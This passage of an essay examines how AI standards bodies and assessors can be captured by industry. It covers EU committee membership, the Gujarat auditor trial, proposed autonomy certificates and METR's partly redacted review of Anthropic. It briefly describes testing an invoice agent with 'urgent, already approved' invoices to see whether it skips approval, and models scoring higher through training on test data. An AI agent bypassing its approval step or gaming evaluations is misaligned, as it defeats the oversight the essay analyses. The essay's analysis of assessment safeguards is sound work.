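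The penalty in the second column is four times as high, but lying is still advantageous because detection is less likely. Understatement is probably harder to detect in practice too, because an approval step in the software supports the claim of a low level even if nobody reads the requests.

The calculation leaves out a firm's reputation and its staff's honesty, which stop many false claims that would otherwise be profitable. It also assumes the claim is plainly false, but when the definition is vague, a firm can choose the reading that suits it with almost no risk of a penalty.

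The same incentives affect the people who write a scale, and a strict scale does not prove that they were disinterested. Hydrolevel's competitor gained from a strict reading of the boiler code, while the firms that promoted ISO/IEC 42001 would have gained from a looser standard. Physicians may gain from a medical scale that gives them more to do.

### Who sits on the AI committees

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who was writing the EU's AI standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members, finding 143 people in total.

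| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American firms, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership, but saw no reason to think self-reporting favoured one side. It probably does, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. The Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200 and included all 143 on the list, the true share of corporations and consultancies could have been from 39% to 68%.

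The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's makeup. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire, launched by the committee in March 2025, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In the questionnaire's results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

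The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have classified people differently. An "independent" expert could be a consultant whom the campaigners would have counted as industry. The Commission gave no response rate, and the full results are on a platform open only to participants. Neither count is good enough to establish whether industry has a majority.

Who does the work may also matter more than the number of seats. One official told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people on a national AI committee followed its work, and at most five wrote the standards. An expert described hearing people from seven countries make nearly the same point at a meeting, then realising they all had the same manager. Both spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check how typical this is.

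The members of national committees are easier to count, and these committees matter because national bodies cast the votes. On the British committee, only 2 of 89 members came from civil society, and over half came from industry. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. WITNESS, a human rights group that has taken part through the British body since March 2026, reports in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that participants are still overwhelmingly company representatives. WITNESS wants more influence for groups like itself, but its description agrees with the counts.

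The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later.

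### The case for letting industry write the rules

The best argument for industry's role is that industry knows how the systems work. A committee of lawyers and campaigners could agree that an invoice agent must "stop when uncertain", but they would need engineers to tell them whether the agent can measure its own uncertainty, and what happens to a payment if the agent stops halfway through it. If they got this wrong, the standard might require a safeguard that doesn't work.

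The Commission makes this argument in its reply to the Ombudsman and adds that companies are the main users of these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and that the committee would lose much of the knowledge it needs.

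Companies can also ignore a voluntary standard that doesn't fit their products. Even a standard written by a perfectly balanced committee has no effect if firms keep using their own definitions. This part of the argument is plausible but harder to document, since few people study unused standards.

Other interests also have some power on JTC 21. An organisation that represents small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The European trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and it can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect.

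Taking part does not prove capture. Firms may send people because the rules will affect them, just as trade unions do. A firm's proposal can be both self-interested and correct, as Allied's objection to plastic tubing may have been. Critics who count seats have shown that industry has an opportunity to bend the standards, but they need further evidence to show that it has.

These arguments justify giving companies a large role in drafting. They are weaker arguments for secrecy, because an engineer's knowledge is just as useful to a committee if the public knows who employs the engineer.

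### Telling expertise from capture

Better evidence would come from what a committee decided and how its scale works in use.

| What to examine | Suggests expertise | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between drafts | The committee accepts well-supported changes from anyone | It accepts members' changes without evidence and rejects well-supported ones from outsiders |
| Position of a threshold | Errors or harm change markedly at that point | It falls just below what members' products can do, and nothing else changes there |
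| Decisions that cost members money | Members sometimes lose | Members lose only on minor points |
| Blind grading of similar products | Members' and rivals' products get the same level | Members' products get higher levels where these sell, or lower ones where they bring duties |
| Results after publication | The levels predict how much supervision a system needs | The levels predict sales or lighter duties, but not performance |

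Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. Members' products may pass a threshold because their makers are the best engineers, and a committee may reject an outsider's proposal for good technical reasons. Innocent explanations would be much less plausible if several of the signs appeared together.

Blind grading would probably be the most informative test, because nobody has to guess at motives. Researchers could remove the brand names from 20 invoice systems, have independent assessors place them on the scale, and compare the results with the levels the sellers claim. If members' claims were wrong in the profitable direction more often than other firms' claims, that would be good evidence of a problem with the scale or its enforcement.

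The first row needs records that outsiders usually can't get. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. The public can comment on a draft once it reaches public enquiry, but can't find out who proposed a particular sentence or what the committee said about it.

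## Safeguards for standards bodies and assessors

Most safeguards against capture are supported only by case histories and plausible arguments. The main exception is changing who chooses and pays the assessor, which four economists tested in a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom the plant hires and pays. Auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit a plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

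Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, picked about half at random, and changed four things for those plants over two years:

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
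| Assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Pay | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Payment that depends on the result, and audits too cheap to do properly |
| Rechecks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning | Invented readings |
| Accuracy bonus (second year) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Careless or biased readings |

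Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors.

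The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look compliant but not suspiciously good. An outsider could check AI grades for a similar pattern, such as unusually many products that barely reach a level their sellers want.

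The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with rechecks. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. A standards body that copied only the rechecks shouldn't expect the same results.

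The 20% rate also works better against an assessor with many clients. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies one report will probably escape, but one who falsifies 15 has a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding every recheck. An assessor who grades three AI products a year would face the same risk only at a higher recheck rate.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries, and there are reasons to doubt that they would apply unchanged to AI. A second laboratory can check a pollution reading by sampling the same chimney, but trained raters can disagree about an AI system's autonomy even when they read the same code. The trial could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, while far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI agent. The Gujarat regulator can close a plant or cut off its electricity,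 but most autonomy scales have no penalties.

The method should transfer best to questions a second assessor can check, such as whether an invoice system can send money without approval or how many planted errors a clerk catches. Rechecks would be less useful for settling whether the system is a "collaborator" or a "consultant".

### The other safeguards

The table covers the main options for a body that writes or applies an autonomy scale.

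| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating writers, assessors and sellers | Assessors favouring their own members or products | Less shared expertise | Gujarat, for assessors and their clients; otherwise case histories |
| Funding that doesn't depend on results | Lenient grades to keep a client | Someone else has to pay | Gujarat; research on credit ratings |
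| Disclosure of interests and votes | Hidden conflicts and packed meetings | Some experts may stay away | Court cases |
| Paid seats for users and workers | Drafts that only sellers can afford to follow | Fees, travel and training | Mostly argument |
| Private test sets | Training on the test | New questions, which outsiders can't inspect | A well-understood problem; little evidence from autonomy tests |
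| Appeal | Careless or biased decisions | Delay, which suits firms with lawyers | Mixed case histories |
| Expiry and retesting | Grades for software that has since changed | Repeated tests | Good reasoning; unknown cost |
| Public correction | Wrong grades that stay in use | Embarrassment and legal risk | Case histories |

Engineers from the industry can help write a questionnaire, but a different organisation should mark the answers. TM Forum's validation service doesn't separate these roles. Neither the writer nor the marker should sell the products or advise on how to pass. Evidence on credit ratings supports having someone other than the assessed companies pay the assessors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business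 at stake.

Disclosure would probably have helped in the boiler case, since ASME didn't know who had drafted the question it was answering. It would have helped less in the plastic tubing dispute, because the steel companies' votes would have counted even if everyone had known who cast them. A published list of new members might still have led the association to postpone the meeting. Disclosure may also make engineers less willing to vote against their employers. Publishing affiliations and conflicts but not individual remarks would reduce that problem.

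Paid seats are fairly cheap. If a clerk attends for 20 days a year at €300 a day and spends €2,000 on travel, four such seats cost €32,000 a year. But the clerk may still lack the technical help to challenge a draft, and whoever pays might choose agreeable representatives. Unions and consumer groups could choose them instead.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) explains why private tests need regular replacement. Developers often retrain their models on recent public data, so a published test can end up in the training data. Training on questions that merely resemble the test can also raise a model's score. Keeping a test private doesn't stop a firm from taking it many times and publishing only the best score, so the assessor also has to limit attempts or publish all the scores. Releasing retired questions would let outsiders check them for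 mistakes.

An appeal can come too late to undo the damage. The maker of plastic tubing was granted an appeal but still waited four years for the electrical code to include its product. A deadline for deciding appeals would help, as would marking a disputed grade as provisional until the appeal ends.

The need for expiry dates is clearest for products that change without changing their names. Manheim and colleagues point out that within a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, began accepting images and then began producing them. Hsu and colleagues mention that banks could go further than waiting for a change and let a profile lapse every few weeks or months unless someone renewed it with fresh information. They would limit the work by distinguishing changes that void a profile from those that need only a partial retest or have no effect. An invoice agent needs a full retest if it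 gains the power to send money, but no retest if only the colour of its buttons changes.

Corrections also have to reach the people who relied on the mistake, and ASME's correction came too late to help Hydrolevel. An assessor could keep a public register of its grades and notify known buyers when a grade changes.

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report failures even if the firm fixes them before release. Otherwise, if an assessor finds that an agent can bypass its approval step and the seller quietly fixes the flaw, the next buyer won't learn that the seller's own checks missed it. But with this rule, firms may show assessors less when the assessment is voluntary.

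### Autonomy certificates

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which would cap an agent's level, combine private testing with retesting after changes. The process would go as follows:

1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. It sets out objectives that the agent must meet and evidence that it meets them.
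2. The developer gives an outside body the case and a working copy of the agent.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests to see whether the agent meets those objectives.
4. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate. If not, it tells the developer, who can submit a new version of the agent, the case or both.
5. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's technical details, where other developers and agents can read it.
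6. If the agent's specifications or environment change, the developer applies again. The body can speed up its review of a minor change.

Suppose a seller wants a Level 4 certificate for an invoice agent that stops for approval before every payment. The seller's autonomy case might include the code for the approval step and logs from 1,000 trial invoices. The outside body could then test the agent with invoices marked "urgent, already approved" to see whether it skips the approval step. If the seller later lets the agent change suppliers' bank details, the certificate no longer covers the agent.

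Feng and colleagues suggest that certificates could help assessors focus on long-term planning in Level 4 and 5 agents, and on how Level 2 and 3 agents decide when to ask for help. Certificates could also help developers avoid building a team entirely out of Level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

Because the certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy, it helps prevent understatement of an agent's autonomy but gives buyers little protection against sellers who exaggerate it. It also can't show whether the buyer's staff review the agent's work, and a clerk may approve everything without looking. An assessor would need to test the clerk as well, or at least state how much attention the clerk is assumed to pay.

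The fourth step also conflicts with Manheim and colleagues' advice. If a developer can fail, adjust the agent and try again in private, the public sees only the pass. Publishing the number of attempts and the reasons for each failure would fix much of this problem.

### An audit standards board

Manheim and colleagues argue that writing additional fixed standards for AI audits is harmful because such standards conflict and go out of date, and firms ignore them. They instead propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep audit methods current, with companies, auditors, regulators, outside experts and the public taking part.

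The proposed AI board is modeled on the standing board that gives American accountants guidance when a new kind of transaction appears. It would set broad principles, such as openness about how a company trained a model, and some minimum rules. Working groups would handle particular uses, since software that designs car parts needs stricter checks than software that designs scenery for a game.

Auditors would examine the company as well as its product. They would look at how it collects data, whether staff can report safety problems, and who can stop a project. This could help them assess autonomy levels, because an approval step works only if the person responsible for it has time to use it and won't get into trouble for saying no.

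The board would not decide what companies may do. Manheim and colleagues compare an AI audit to a financial one, in which an auditor can report that a firm's debts exceed its assets without "failing" the firm. An AI auditor could likewise report that a clerk approves 500 payments with one click, and let the customer or regulator decide whether that is acceptable. The auditor would then have less reason to soften the finding, though a client could still press for a good report.

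A board that answers questions quickly could settle whether a single click on a batch counts as approval long before a committee revised its standard. But quick interpretation also failed at ASME, where one volunteer answered a question that a competitor had planted. The board would need at least two people to approve each answer, and it should publish who asked each question.

Manheim and colleagues concede that their board would not by itself solve regulatory capture. They make the modest and probably fair claim that open work should make progress, or the lack of it, easier to see.

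### Who would pay, and who could refuse

Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, non-profits or companies could issue certificates, but don't say who would pay them or whether a developer could refuse to take part. Manheim and colleagues also leave open how their board would be funded. These gaps matter because if developers could choose among competing certificate companies and pay the one they chose, they would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

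| Who pays | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The firm being assessed | Simple | The assessor wants to keep the client |
| Buyers | They want accurate grades | Each would rather let another buyer pay |
| All sellers, through a levy | No seller pays for its own result | Someone has to make them contribute |
| Government | It can fund work that nobody else will | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
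| Donors | Independent of sales | The money may run out |

A levy is closest to the Gujarat design, although the researchers there raised the central fund for the trial and so didn't have to find a permanent source of money. It could also be easier on small firms. The previous section imagined two sellers each paying €200,000 for a certificate, one with €1 billion in revenue and the other with €2 million. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would take €1 million from the large firm and €2,000 from the small one, and the total would fund five assessments at that price. Because nearly all the money would come from the large firm, it must not be able to stop paying when it dislikes a grade.

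Some companies refuse audits even when the law requires them. In the trial's first year, 70% of plants under the new system and 74% of the others submitted a report. Of the rest, some had closed, some argued that the rule didn't cover them, and some chose to risk a penalty. An AI company could leave a voluntary scheme much more easily, perhaps for another that let it choose the assessor. Random assignment of assessors will therefore probably last only if a law, an insurer or a group of large customers requires it.

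### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows how independent an assessor can be when the company may still refuse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up AI development. It had internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

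METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working fully alone, though METR saw signs that this could soon change.

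An outside assessor was useful here partly because the company's own staff gave unreliable estimates. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because a speedup for one person doesn't imply an equal speedup for the company.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, but METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

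| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor? | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who paid? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Who decided the conclusions? | METR |
| Who decided which evidence to publish? | Anthropic |
| Who set the threshold for extra precautions? | Anthropic |

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risks METR was studying. But a reader can't tell whether a given redaction protected the public or only the company's lead.

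A second assessor could read the full evidence under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. This would work like the rechecks in Gujarat and wouldn't give competitors the details. Manheim and colleagues accept such agreements as long as the agreements are public, so that readers know what an auditor isn't allowed to reveal.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

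According to the public August report, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and a figure above 2 was considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

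Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish said in his statement that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

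How a company words such a threshold can decide whether it has crossed it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. A threshold of 2 has then been reached if it covers total progress, but not if it covers only AI's contribution. METR's range is also wide enough to support either answer. When the company writes the threshold and controls the evidence, an independent assessor can challenge the company's answer but can't establish whether the threshold has been crossed.

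The company also had incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may attract investors, but it can also bring extra duties under the company's own policy. METR took no fee, which removes one obvious source of bias. However, it depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite it back.

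### Slow rules and captured governments

Strict procedures take time, and an AI product may change several times while a committee waits for comments and appeals. If the official scale arrives too late, companies will use their own. This is a good reason to reserve the slow procedure for definitions and let assessors update their tests more often. Rechecks, expiry dates and public corrections apply after publication, so they needn't delay a first version. Weak safeguards can also cause delays. The dispute over adopting an existing international standard held up the EU's quality management standard for more than a year.

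Governments can also be captured if they are given the job. Officials may want a domestic company to succeed or may hope to work for it later, and they often depend on it for technical advice. They can also neglect the job. Before the Gujarat trial, the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The Gujarat system also offers some protection against officials. If a lottery assigns the assessor and a separate body repeats some of the tests, a minister has fewer chances to arrange a favourable grade. But someone still has to decide which assessors may enter the lottery, and it won't help much if a government admits only two firms that both want its contracts. Publishing the admission criteria and each assessor's recheck results would make such favouritism easier to spot.
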